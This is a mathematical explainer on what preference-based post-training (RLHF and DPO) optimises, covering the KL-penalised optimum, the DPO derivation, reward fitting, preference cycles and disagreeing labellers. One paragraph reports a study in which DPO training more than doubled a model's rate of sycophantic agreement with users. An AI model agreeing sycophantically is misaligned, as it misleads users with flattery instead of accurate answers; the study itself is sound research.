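# What preference-based post-training of language models optimises

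## Preference training and four meanings of "optimise"

Preference-based post-training adjusts a language model using records of choices between answers. A labeller reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one, and training shifts the model towards answers like those that labellers pick. The two best-known methods are reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimisation (DPO). RLHF fits a scoring model to the choices and then trains the language model to produce answers that score well. DPO trains the language model on the choices directly.

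Researchers disagree about what preference-based post-training methods optimise. On the usual account, they maximise a learned reward while limiting drift from a starting model. On rival accounts, they raise a win rate, imitate the answers that people preferred, or match density ratios under a Bregman divergence (a general measure of error). Some of this disagreement is mathematical, but much of it arises because people use "optimise" in at least four senses.

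### The pipeline

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$, written $\pi(y \mid x)$, is the product of these probabilities for the tokens in the response. The policy is the model being trained, viewed as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt.

Pretraining fits the model to a very large body of text, good and bad alike. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) gave an example of why developers then train the model further. If half of all people believe a misconception, a model should be able to recognise it, but should not assert it in half of its answers about the subject.

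*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT from GPT-3, using a pipeline that became the standard reference point. About 40 contractors wrote sample answers for a training set of some 13,000 prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to reproduce them, a step called supervised fine-tuning. The contractors then ranked between four and nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. Most of these responses came from fine-tuned models. A ranking of four responses yields six pairs and a ranking of nine yields 36, each pair consisting of a preferred response and a rejected one.

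RLHF and DPO differ from this point on. For RLHF, Ouyang and colleagues trained a second network, the reward model, to predict the contractors' choices. The policy then generated responses to new prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm (proximal policy optimisation, or PPO) made high-scoring responses more probable. A penalty grew as the policy moved away from the fine-tuned model, which stayed fixed as the reference model. DPO uses the pairs and the reference model to update the policy with one classification loss, without a separate reward model or newly generated responses.

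Labellers preferred the 175-billion-parameter version of InstructGPT, which was trained with RLHF, to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues say that the training reflected mostly the preferences of their labellers and of the researchers who instructed them, not "human values" in any broader sense.

Developers now use preference training as one stage among several. *WildTrace* (2026), a study of training-data detection, lists supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning as the usual parts of a post-training recipe. In recent model reports, the reinforcement learning mostly concerns tasks with a checkable answer, such as a maths problem or a program with tests, where a script supplies the reward. In *Olmo 3*, a report on open models from the Allen Institute for AI, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) ran all three stages in order and found that they affected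 scores differently. On the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, DPO raised the score on AlpacaEval, where a judge model compares chat answers, from 69.1 to 78.6. Extended reinforcement learning returned it to 69.1 but raised the score on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition from 70.7 to 78.1. The preference pairs for that model came from other models rather than human choices, with an answer from Qwen3 32B counted as preferred and one from the far smaller Qwen3 0.6B as rejected. In *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), the developers explain that they chose checkable rewards over RLHF because every prompt in their data has a programmatic test and the noise of a reward model could swamp the training signal. The "standard paradigm" in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) is supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation, in which a teacher model's probabilities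 correct the policy on its own responses. It has no separate preference stage. A claim about preference training therefore covers only one part of post-training, and for some models perhaps none of it.

### One prompt and three responses

A very small example is enough to test most claims about these methods. It has one prompt and three possible responses, A, B and C. The reference model produces them with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and their true rewards are 0, 1 and 2. The best response is therefore the rarest, and the reference model's average reward is 0.5.

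Labellers choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, the usual statistical model of paired comparisons, in which only the difference in reward matters:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The left side is the probability that a labeller prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$, and $r$ is the reward. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability, with $\sigma(0) = 0.5$. A reward gap of 1 gives a preference probability of 0.731, and a gap of 2 gives 0.881. The two responses in a pair are independent samples from the reference model, as in the DPO procedure of Rafailov and colleagues.

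| Pair | Chance of drawing the pair | Higher-reward response | Chance that the labeller prefers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.36 | B | 0.731 |
| A and C | 0.12 | C | 0.881 |
| B and C | 0.06 | C | 0.731 |
| Same response twice | 0.46 | none | no information |

Nearly half of the draws carry no information, and C appears in only a third of the pairs that do. These proportions matter if the frequency of responses in the data shapes the result.

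The noise level in the example is realistic. Two labellers who choose independently agree about 61% of the time when the choice probability is 0.731, and about 79% of the time when it is 0.881. The training labellers of Ouyang and colleagues agreed 72.6% of the time, which lies between the two. The Bradley–Terry assumption is less realistic. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) points out that people sometimes prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. No assignment of rewards can reproduce such a cycle. The assumption holds exactly in the example, so inconsistent labellers are not the reason when two accounts of the example disagree.

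### Three formulas

The reward model comes from minimising this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RM}}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset of comparisons, $y_w$ is the preferred ("winning") response and $y_l$ is the rejected ("losing") one. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the dataset, $r_\phi(x,y)$ is the number the reward model outputs, and $\phi$ denotes the model's adjustable parameters. The logarithm is natural, here and below. The loss is small when the reward model gives high probability to the choices labellers made.

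A reward model that scores A, B and C equally has a loss of 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) on every pair. With the true rewards, the average loss over pairs of different responses falls to 0.534. More data cannot lower it further because the labellers are noisy.

The second formula is the objective that RLHF maximises once the reward model is fixed:

$$\max_{\theta}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

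The policy is now $\pi_\theta$, with parameters $\theta$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model. This time the dataset supplies only prompts, and the policy generates the responses ($y\sim\pi_\theta$). The reward term is the average score of these responses. The positive number $\beta$ sets the weight of the other term, the drift penalty.

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

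$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

It is zero when $p$ and $q$ are identical and positive otherwise. Swapping the two can change its value greatly. Suppose a policy never gives C and gives A that much more often, so that its probabilities for A, B and C are 0.7, 0.3 and 0. The divergence is 0.108 with the policy first but infinite with the reference model first, because the sum then averages over the reference model's responses, and one in ten of those is C, which the policy cannot produce.

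When one of the distributions is a target, the KL divergence is usually called forward if the target comes first and reverse if it comes second, as in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026). Minimising forward KL spreads a policy over everything the target produces. Minimising reverse KL lets the policy concentrate on part of the target but penalises it heavily for responses that the target almost never gives. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) calls forward KL "mass-covering" and reverse KL "mode-seeking". If the reference model is treated as the target, the drift penalty in RLHF is a reverse KL. The penalty is small for a policy that drops C, but infinite for one that produces a response D that the reference model never gives.

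Beta sets how much extra reward is needed to offset a given divergence from the reference model. A policy that always gives C receives a reward of 2 at a divergence of 2.303, so it scores $2 - 2.303\beta$ on the objective, against 0.5 for the reference model. The all-C policy therefore scores higher than the reference model at a beta of 0.5 but lower at a beta of 1.

The third formula is the DPO loss. It needs one new quantity, the implicit reward $s_\theta$ of a response:

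$$s_\theta(x,y) = \beta\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,/\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

The implicit reward is positive for a response that has become more probable than it was under the reference model, and negative for one that has become less so. The DPO loss has the same shape as the reward-model loss, with the implicit reward standing where the reward model's score stood:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w) - s_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$ Rafailov and colleagues obtained the loss from the RLHF objective by a change of variables that expresses a reward through the policy that is optimal for it.

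The rejected response matters in practice as well as in the formula. Ettinger and colleagues found that more supervised training on Qwen3 32B's answers made their already fine-tuned reasoning model worse, but pairing such answers with worse ones and applying DPO improved it on many benchmarks.

### Loss, target, path and behaviour

"What does it optimise?" can be a question about the loss, the number that the training code computes. The answer can be found by reading the code, but not always from the method's name. For instance, the main InstructGPT models were trained to maximise the RLHF objective plus a term for the log probability of ordinary pretraining text. Ouyang and colleagues added this term because reinforcement learning alone had lowered scores on public language benchmarks. The DPO loss contains no KL divergence and no responses from the current policy, so the common statement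 that DPO maximises reward under a KL penalty does not describe its loss.

One meaning of "optimise" concerns the target distribution, which is the policy that would minimise the loss given unlimited data and an unrestricted model. Supervised fine-tuning has the simplest target. Huang and colleagues explain that its loss equals the forward KL from the data to the policy plus a constant, so the target is the distribution of responses in the data. If a demonstrator answers the example prompt with C half of the time, the target gives C half of the time, whatever the rewards are. For RLHF, the target depends on the rewards, the reference model and beta. Most of the dispute between the rival accounts is about targets, and proofs can settle much of it if both sides accept the same assumptions about the data.

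The target distribution can also change as the policy changes. For example, in reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, Huang and colleagues take the target to be the current policy restricted to its correct answers.

We can infer little from a target about the sequence of policies that training passes through. Raheja and Pochhi note that the KL constraint in DPO holds only at the optimum and does not restrain the policies on the way there. For the pair in which a labeller preferred C to B, with beta at 1, the loss is 0.693 at the start, when the policy equals the reference model. If the probability of C then falls from 0.1 to 0.05 and that of B from 0.3 to 0.05, with A taking up the rest, the loss drops to 0.288, although the preferred response has become half as likely and the average true reward has fallen from 0.5 to 0.15. Pairs that include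 A would counteract this shift, but a finite dataset may not have enough of them. Lambert, in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, describes the same pattern in real training, where both probabilities can fall as long as the rejected one falls further.

The path also matters because developers rarely train until the loss is minimised. Ettinger and colleagues trained with DPO for a single pass over the data and found that stopping early was important for good performance. They chose the learning rate and dataset size by benchmark results, so they kept the model that scored best rather than the one that minimised the loss.

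Most people outside the field who ask what preference training optimises want to know how the model will behave on new prompts. That depends on how the network generalises, which none of the three formulas describes. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) measured how often the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model agreed sycophantically with users at each stage of its training. The rate more than doubled after the DPO stage and stayed high through the reinforcement learning that followed. A large part of the DPO data, 125,000 pairs, was labelled by always preferring Qwen3 32B's answer to Qwen3 0.6B's, regardless of whether either answer agreed with the user. Training on those pairs alone produced more sycophantic agreement than training only on the DPO pairs that a GPT model had judged.

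## Reward maximisation with a penalty for drift

The usual account of preference training is based on the RLHF objective. For any reward function and any positive beta, a one-line formula gives the exact policy that maximises this objective. Solving that formula for the reward leads to the DPO loss.

### The optimum in closed form

Take a single prompt and leave it out of the notation. Both terms of the objective average over the policy's own responses, so they fit into one sum:

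$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\Big[r(y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\Big]$$

Now take a factor of $-\beta$ out of the bracket and write $r(y)/\beta$ as the logarithm of its own exponential. The two logarithms merge:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\exp\big(r(y)/\beta\big)}$$

The sum would be a KL divergence if the denominators added up to 1 over all responses. In general they add up to some other number, the normaliser $Z$, and dividing by it gives a proper probability distribution:

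$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\exp\big(r(y)/\beta\big), \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\exp\big(r(y)/\beta\big)$$

In terms of $\pi^*$, the objective becomes

$$J(\pi) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The normaliser depends on the reward, the reference model and $\beta$, but not on the policy. Training can therefore raise $J$ only by shrinking the divergence, which is zero when the policy equals $\pi^*$ and positive otherwise. So $\pi^*$ is the only maximiser, and the maximum of $J$ is $\beta\log Z$. With many prompts, the argument applies to each one separately, because an unrestricted policy can change its answers to one prompt without affecting the others. Rafailov and colleagues give this derivation in an appendix and credit the result to earlier work.

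The identity holds for every policy, so penalised reward and closeness to $\pi^*$ rank all policies in the same order. The two objectives differ only by a constant and a factor of beta, so describing RLHF as maximising penalised reward or as matching a distribution makes no difference to the target.

The drift penalty is easy to confuse with the divergence in the last formula, a reverse KL with $\pi^*$ as the target. The drift penalty measures the distance from the policy to the reference model, where training starts, while the reverse KL measures the distance from the policy to $\pi^*$, where training would ideally end.

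### The example at several values of beta

In the three-response example with beta at 1, the reference probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 are multiplied by $e^0$, $e^1$ and $e^2$. The products are 0.600, 0.815 and 0.739, which sum to 2.154. Dividing each product by that sum gives the optimum in the third row below.

| Beta | A | B | C | Average reward | KL from the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
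| Reference model | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.569 | 0.315 | 0.116 | 0.546 | 0.002 |
| 1 | 0.279 | 0.379 | 0.343 | 1.064 | 0.297 |
| 0.5 | 0.072 | 0.268 | 0.660 | 1.587 | 1.061 |
| 0.1 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | above 0.999 | 2.000 | 2.301 |

At beta 1, the policy that always gives C scores $-0.3026$. The identity gives the same value, since $\beta\log Z$ is 0.7675, the policy's divergence from the optimum is $\log(1/0.343) = 1.0701$, and $0.7675 - 1.0701 = -0.3026$.

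At beta 1 the optimum still gives B more probability than C, although C has the higher reward and labellers prefer it to B 73% of the time. The ratio of two probabilities under the optimum shows why:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)}\times\exp\Big(\frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}\Big)$$

The reference model gives C a third as often as B. With beta at 1, the reward gap of 1 multiplies that ratio by 2.718, which brings it to 0.906, so the policy still gives C slightly less often than B. C overtakes B only when beta falls below 0.910. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, derive the general condition. The preferred response does not become the more likely one whenever its log probability under the reference model is lower than the other response's by at least the reward gap divided by beta. The policy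 then gives the worse answer more often, but as they say, this is not a failure of RLHF. The policy has made the best trade between reward and drift that its objective allows.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the odds that labellers prefer one response to the other equal the exponential of the reward gap. The formula above therefore multiplies the reference model's odds by the labellers' odds raised to the power $1/\beta$. For C against B, the labellers' odds are 0.731 to 0.269, or 2.718. When $\beta$ is 1, the reference model's odds are multiplied by 2.718. When $\beta$ is 0.1, they are multiplied by 2.718 to the tenth power, or about 22,000, and a preference that more than a quarter of labellers would contradict becomes a near certainty. This is the loss of variety that people associate with a small $\beta$.

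Rafailov and colleagues used a beta of 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarising forum posts. Their models did not have to collapse onto single answers, despite what the table might suggest, because C already had a probability of 0.1, whereas any particular long response is extremely improbable. If each token in a 100-token response has a probability of 0.5, the whole response has a probability of about $10^{-30}$, and a policy that always gave it would have a divergence of 69 from the reference model. At beta 0.1, the penalty would be 6.9 units of reward. Always giving that response would beat typical answers from the reference model only if labellers preferred it to them about 999 times in 1,000.

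For the same reason, how far the policy drifts depends on the scale of the rewards as well as on beta. If the rewards in the example were 0, 2 and 4 instead of 0, 1 and 2, the optimum at beta 1 would move to the row now labelled 0.5, and its divergence from the reference model would rise from 0.297 to 1.061. Beta is therefore closer to an exchange rate between reward and drift, although Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes it as explicitly setting the KL distance in DPO.

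### The reference model as a prior

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, noticed that the formula for the optimum has the form of Bayes' rule. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis, then rescales the results to sum to 1. In their reading, the reference model is the prior, the exponentiated reward $\exp(r/\beta)$ takes the place of the probability of the evidence, and $\pi^*$ is the posterior.

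The "evidence" is the artificial event that the response is optimal. Korbak and colleagues set the probability of this event to the exponential of the reward, which requires that no reward be above zero. Subtracting 2 from every reward in the example meets this requirement without changing the labellers' choices or the optimum. At beta 1, the event's probability is then 0.135 for A, 0.368 for B and 1 for C.

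These numbers can be used to sample from the RLHF optimum without any training. A sampler draws responses from the reference model and keeps each A with probability 0.135, each B with probability 0.368, and every C. It keeps about 29% of the draws, and among these A, B and C have shares of 0.279, 0.379 and 0.343. Filtering a model's outputs and training it with RLHF can thus be two ways of approximating the same posterior. The training approach is called variational inference, which means searching the distributions that a network can represent for the one with the smallest KL divergence to the posterior.

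The Bayesian reading explains the drift penalty, which can otherwise look like an ad hoc fix. Without the penalty, the optimal policy puts all its probability on whatever has the highest reward, which is C in the example. Korbak and colleagues stress that this would happen even with perfect exploration and a reward that captured human preferences perfectly. Rafailov and colleagues justify the penalty partly by the separate problem of a flawed reward, since the penalty keeps the policy near responses on which the reward model is accurate. This justification doesn't fit the Bayesian reading, in which the prior expresses which responses are plausible and the reward is evidence to be taken at face value.

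This reading is useful in practice because it separates choosing a target from reaching it. If a trained model behaves badly, either $\pi^*$ was a bad distribution to aim for or training did not get close to it. More or better optimisation helps with the second problem but can make the first worse.

Korbak and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework. They argue that reward maximisation without the KL term degenerates, while methods that minimise a KL divergence without being equivalent to reinforcement learning work well. They cite Generative Distributional Control, which minimises a forward KL to its target and obtains comparable results. This is a good argument that a language model needs a spread-out target, but a weaker one that reward maximisation is incidental, because the reward is still in the formula for $\pi^*$. At beta 0.1 in the example, the reward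 determines nearly everything about the target.

Bayes' rule does not settle which reward to use or how much weight to give it. Ordinary Bayesian updating counts each piece of evidence once, whereas beta lets a developer count it ten times or a tenth of a time. In their appendix, Korbak and colleagues absorb beta into the reward, which is mathematically harmless, but the developer must still choose its value. They acknowledge that their view offers little guidance on such settings. They also take the reward model as given, although they point out that training it involves choices about annotators, guidelines and pay.

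They mention a result from Bai and colleagues that the reading does not yet explain. Over the course of RLHF training, average reward was roughly linear in the square root of the KL divergence from the reference model. The optima in the table come close to this pattern, since the gain in average reward over the reference model is between 0.95 and 1.06 times the square root of the divergence in every row. But each row is the endpoint for a different beta, whereas Bai and colleagues measured policies during training, on the way to an endpoint.

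The equivalence with Bayesian inference also concerns the optimal policy. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) cautions that the formal result probably does not hold when developers limit drift by stopping training once the divergence reaches a threshold, as they often do. If training stops at a divergence of 0.297, the resulting policy need not be the optimal one with that divergence.

### From the optimum to the DPO loss

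For a real language model, nobody can compute $\pi^*$ directly from its formula, because $Z$ sums over every possible response. The DPO derivation removes $Z$ in three steps.

It begins by solving the formula for the reward. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$r(y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} + \beta\log Z$$

The first term on the right is the implicit reward of the optimal policy. For response C with $\beta = 1$, it is $\log(0.343/0.1)$, or 1.232. Adding $\log Z$, which is 0.768, recovers the true reward of 2.

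Next, substitute this expression into the Bradley–Terry model. Both rewards contain the same $\beta\log Z$, so it cancels from their difference:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_2)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)}\Big)$$

This equation links the labellers' observable choices to the unknown optimal policy. The final step is to replace $\pi^*$ with a trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ and adjust $\theta$ to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which is ordinary maximum-likelihood estimation. The DPO loss is the average negative log probability of those choices.

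The cancellation is harmless because adding the same number to every reward for a prompt changes neither the preference probabilities nor the optimal policy, as Rafailov and colleagues prove. Rewards that differ only in this way form a family, and the implicit reward is the member for which $Z$ equals 1. Rafailov and colleagues also show that each family has exactly one such member, provided that beta is positive and the reference model gives every response some probability. In the example at beta 1, the implicit reward assigns $-0.768$, 0.232 and 1.232 instead of 0, 1 and 2, with the same gaps. A policy can therefore replace any reward model without restricting which preferences can be expressed.

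With beta set to 1, the optimum from the table has a DPO loss of 0.534 on pairs of different responses, the same minimum that the true rewards reach under the reward-model loss. The policy that puts more than 0.999 of its probability on C has a loss of 2.62, far worse than the untrained reference model's 0.693. Its probabilities imply a reward gap of 10 between C and B, but labellers choose B over C more than a quarter of the time, which is strong evidence against so large a gap. So with noisy labels and enough data, the DPO loss does not push preferred responses up without limit.

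The derivation does not require the RLHF optimum to give the preferred response of each pair a higher probability than the rejected one. Yang and colleagues claim that the substitution is valid only under this condition, and that DPO and RLHF otherwise have different objectives. In the example at beta 1, labellers tend to prefer C to B, but the optimum gives B more often. The same policy still minimises the DPO loss, because the substitution uses only the change in each probability relative to the reference model, and C's probability has more than tripled while B's has grown by about a quarter.

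A low DPO loss does not guarantee that the policy favours the preferred answer. RLHF also lacks this guarantee, and the constraint proposed to provide it changes the target of both methods.

### The premises

The derivation establishes that DPO and RLHF have the same target distribution under four premises:

- Comparisons follow the Bradley–Terry model for some reward function. This requires more than a consistent ranking. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, give the case of labellers who prefer one response to a second with probability 0.6, and the second to a third with probability 0.7. They must then prefer the first to the third with probability 0.778, and real labellers may not.
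- The model class is unrestricted, so the policy can take any distribution over responses to any prompt. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, call such a class tabular. They show that it is enough for the class to contain a policy whose implicit reward matches the true reward, though a real network may not contain one.
- The compared pairs cover the responses. In the example, data on A against B and on B against C would suffice, because the two gaps determine the third. A response that appears in no comparison has no such link to the others, and the loss does not determine its probability.
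- Training minimises the population loss completely. A finite dataset or an early stop can leave the policy somewhere else.

When all four hold, the frequency of each pair in the data does not affect the target. The same policy minimises the expected loss on A against B, on A against C and on B against C, so it also minimises any weighted average of the three. C appears in only a third of the informative pairs sampled from the reference model, but DPO would have the same target if C appeared in all of them.

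RLHF, in turn, requires the reward model to recover the true reward gaps and reinforcement learning to find the optimum for that reward. Rafailov and colleagues tested how well DPO and RLHF trade reward against drift in a setting where they could measure both. They used GPT-2-large to continue the openings of film reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the true reward. For each of 25,000 openings, they sampled four continuations and paired them in all six possible ways. Across 22 training runs with various methods and settings, DPO achieved the highest reward at every level of KL divergence. It also beat a version of PPO that had access to the classifier's scores.

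That version of PPO had the right reward, so a wrong target cannot explain why it found worse trade-offs between reward and divergence than DPO did. Each optimum $\pi^*$ earns the highest reward possible at its own divergence, so a policy that earns less at the same divergence is not the optimum for any beta. The result is less informative about whether DPO reached its theoretical target. DPO's derivation assumes labeller noise that follows the Bradley–Terry model, but the labels in this experiment had no noise, because the preferred continuation in every pair was the one that the classifier rated more positive.

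## What a reward fitted to comparisons represents

The DPO derivation assumes that a single reward function underlies the labellers' choices. Real comparisons come from many people or from other models, so such a function may not exist. Some function still minimises the reward-model loss, and RLHF trains the policy on that function. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, therefore start from the comparisons and work out which reward function the fit produces.

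### The preferences in the data

Take a single prompt again and leave it out of the notation. Let $P(y_1,y_2)$ be the probability that a random record has $y_1$ as the preferred response and $y_2$ as the rejected one. The conditional preference distribution gives, for any two responses, the share of their comparisons that one of them wins:

$$\omega(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{P(y_1,y_2)}{P(y_1,y_2) + P(y_2,y_1)}$$

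In the three-response example, 4.386% of draws put C above B and 1.614% put B above C, so C's share is 0.731. The definition doesn't require a reward or a theory of how labellers decide, but it gives no value for a pair that nobody compared.

Some reward reproduces these preferences through the Bradley–Terry model exactly when there is a positive function $h$ such that, for every compared pair,

$$\frac{P(y_1,y_2)}{P(y_2,y_1)} = \frac{h(y_1)}{h(y_2)}$$

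The left side is the odds that $y_1$ beats $y_2$. These odds must equal a number $h$ for $y_1$ divided by the corresponding number for $y_2$, with no extra factor that depends on both. The reward for each response is $\log h$. In the example, $h$ is 1 for A, 2.718 for B and 7.389 for C.

The Bradley–Terry model always holds if a developer draws the preferred response from one distribution and the rejected response independently from another. The reward is then the log ratio of the two distributions. Pukdee and colleagues suggest using independence as a diagnostic, and warn that the model may not fit pairs in which someone produced the preferred response by editing the rejected one. But the model can fit even when the responses are not independent. It holds exactly in the three-response example, yet C beats A in 10.6% of draws, rather than the 11.6% expected under independence (if a response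 drawn twice counts as both preferred and rejected).

### The fit as a projection

Pukdee and colleagues prove that the reward-model loss splits into a constant and an average divergence:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RM}}(r) = C + Z\,\mathbb{E}_{\{y_1,y_2\}\sim\tilde P}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathrm{Bern}(\omega(y_1\succ y_2))\,\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(\sigma(r(y_1)-r(y_2)))\big)\Big]$$

Here $\mathrm{Bern}(p)$ is a coin that lands heads with probability $p$, and $\tilde P$ is the frequency with which each pair of different responses appears in the data, whichever won. With many prompts, the average is also over prompts. The constants $C$ and $Z$ do not depend on the reward, and $Z$ is 1 if the data contain no pairs of identical responses. In the three-response example, $C$ is the minimum loss of 0.534. A reward model that scores all responses equally has a loss 0.159 higher, and this difference is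 its average divergence from the labellers' preferences.

Fitting a reward is therefore a KL projection. It finds the preferences closest to the data among those that some reward could produce, weighting each pair by how often labellers compared it. These weights do not matter if one reward matches every pair, but otherwise they determine which pairs the fit gets wrong. The same holds for DPO with an unrestricted policy, because the implicit reward enters the same loss. A policy class that cannot express every distribution adds a further restriction, so DPO and RLHF can give different results.

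Pukdee and colleagues checked the theorem on synthetic data. They altered a set of Bradley–Terry preferences in a way that left the best-fitting reward unchanged, then trained on up to 131,072 comparisons. The learned scores approached the best fit with or without the alteration, but the predicted choice probabilities were still wrong by an average of 6.6 percentage points with it and 2.8 without it. Most of that extra error comes from the model's form, so more comparisons would not remove it.

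### Cycles

Suppose that labellers prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each with probability 2/3. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, use this case to show why a single score per response can fail. Each preference has log odds of 0.693, so the log odds around the cycle sum to 2.079. Reward gaps around a cycle always sum to zero:

$$\big(r(A)-r(B)\big) + \big(r(B)-r(C)\big) + \big(r(C)-r(A)\big) = 0$$

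No reward can match all three preferences. If the three pairs are equally common, the projection returns equal rewards for A, B and C and predicts an even split on every pair. RLHF would then leave the reference model unchanged, even though labellers have a clear preference in every comparison.

The result changes if the pairs come from the reference model in the running example, which gives A most often and C least.

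| Preference | Share of informative pairs | Probability in the data | Probability under the best fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 67% | 0.667 | 0.617 |
| C over A | 22% | 0.667 | 0.517 |
| B over C | 11% | 0.667 | 0.367 |

C now has the highest reward, 0.07 above A and 0.54 above B, even though labellers prefer B to C by two to one. The fit is worst on this pair, which is the rarest. C ranks first because labellers prefer it to A, the response the reference model gives most often. If B were the most common response, A would rank first instead, even with the same preferences.

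Cycles occur in real choices. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) cites evidence of inconsistent human judgments going back to Tversky's 1969 work. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) reports a test on language models, which matters when a model labels the pairs. The test uses strong stochastic transitivity, the property that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A beats C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C. Bradley–Terry has this property, as does every other model that adds independent, identically distributed noise to one set of scores. The choices violated it significantly for every combination of language model and dataset, so this kind of noise around a single ranking cannot explain them.

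A more capable reward model does not necessarily help. Reward models turn each response into a vector of features before scoring it, and a coarse set of features can give different responses the same vector. Dong and colleagues split the excess loss into two parts, one from this lost information and one from inconsistency that no score can fit. Richer features reduce the first part but can expose more cycles. On real ratings of jokes and rankings of sushi, the total excess loss was often lowest at an intermediate number of features. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) explains that a model that scores pairs instead of single responses can represent cycles. Training on such a model leads to games between policies.

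### Labellers who disagree

A reward can also fit the comparisons perfectly and still misrepresent the people who made them. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) define hidden context as anything that affects a choice but is not an input to the reward model. The labeller's identity is the obvious example, because developers usually merge everyone's comparisons.

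Suppose that 55% of labellers favour response X over response Y by 3 units of reward, while 45% favour Y by 5 units. Each labeller follows the Bradley–Terry model, so X's supporters choose it 95.3% of the time and Y's supporters choose X 0.7% of the time. The pooled probability of choosing X is

$$0.55 \times 0.953 + 0.45 \times 0.007 = 0.527$$

The fitted reward gap is the log odds of this number, about 0.11 in favour of X. Mean utility is 0.60 higher for Y, because $0.55 \times 3 = 1.65$ and $0.45 \times 5 = 2.25$. If the reference model produces X and Y equally often and beta is 0.1, the RLHF optimum for the fitted reward produces X 75% of the time. The optimum for mean utility would produce Y 99.8% of the time.

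One reward gap can match any probability for a single pair, so this example involves no cycle and no error of fit. The pooled probability barely reflects how strongly the minority prefers Y, because the logistic function flattens out. If Y's supporters favoured it by 50 units instead of 5, the pooled probability of choosing X would fall only from 0.527 to 0.524.

Nobody could recover mean utility from the pooled records in this case, because a population in which everyone favours X by 0.11 would produce the same records, and there mean utility does favour X. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that even unlimited comparisons cannot always identify the order of mean utilities. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about anonymous data and proposes training on pairs of comparisons made by the same labeller. Such pairs could help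 in this example because, if the same person judged X against Y twice with independent noise, the two answers would agree 94% of the time in the divided population and 50% in the uniform one.

The verdict for Y assumes that a unit of reward means the same in both groups. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the strength of a labeller's preference shows only in how consistently they choose, so a labeller who chooses carefully looks like one who cares a great deal.

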